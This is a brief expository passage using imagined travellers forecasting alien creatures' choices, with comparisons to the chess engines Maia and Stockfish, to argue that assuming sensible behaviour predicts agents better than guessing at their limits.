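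The travellers on the distant planet would have no records of the creatures' past choices, so they could not train a model like Maia or know which illusions fooled the creatures. They could still expect sensible behaviour and often be right, especially where the sensible act was easy to find. They would know that the creatures had limits, but guessing at those limits could make the forecasts worse, just as Stockfish predicted people's moves less well when it searched five moves ahead than when it searched fifteen.
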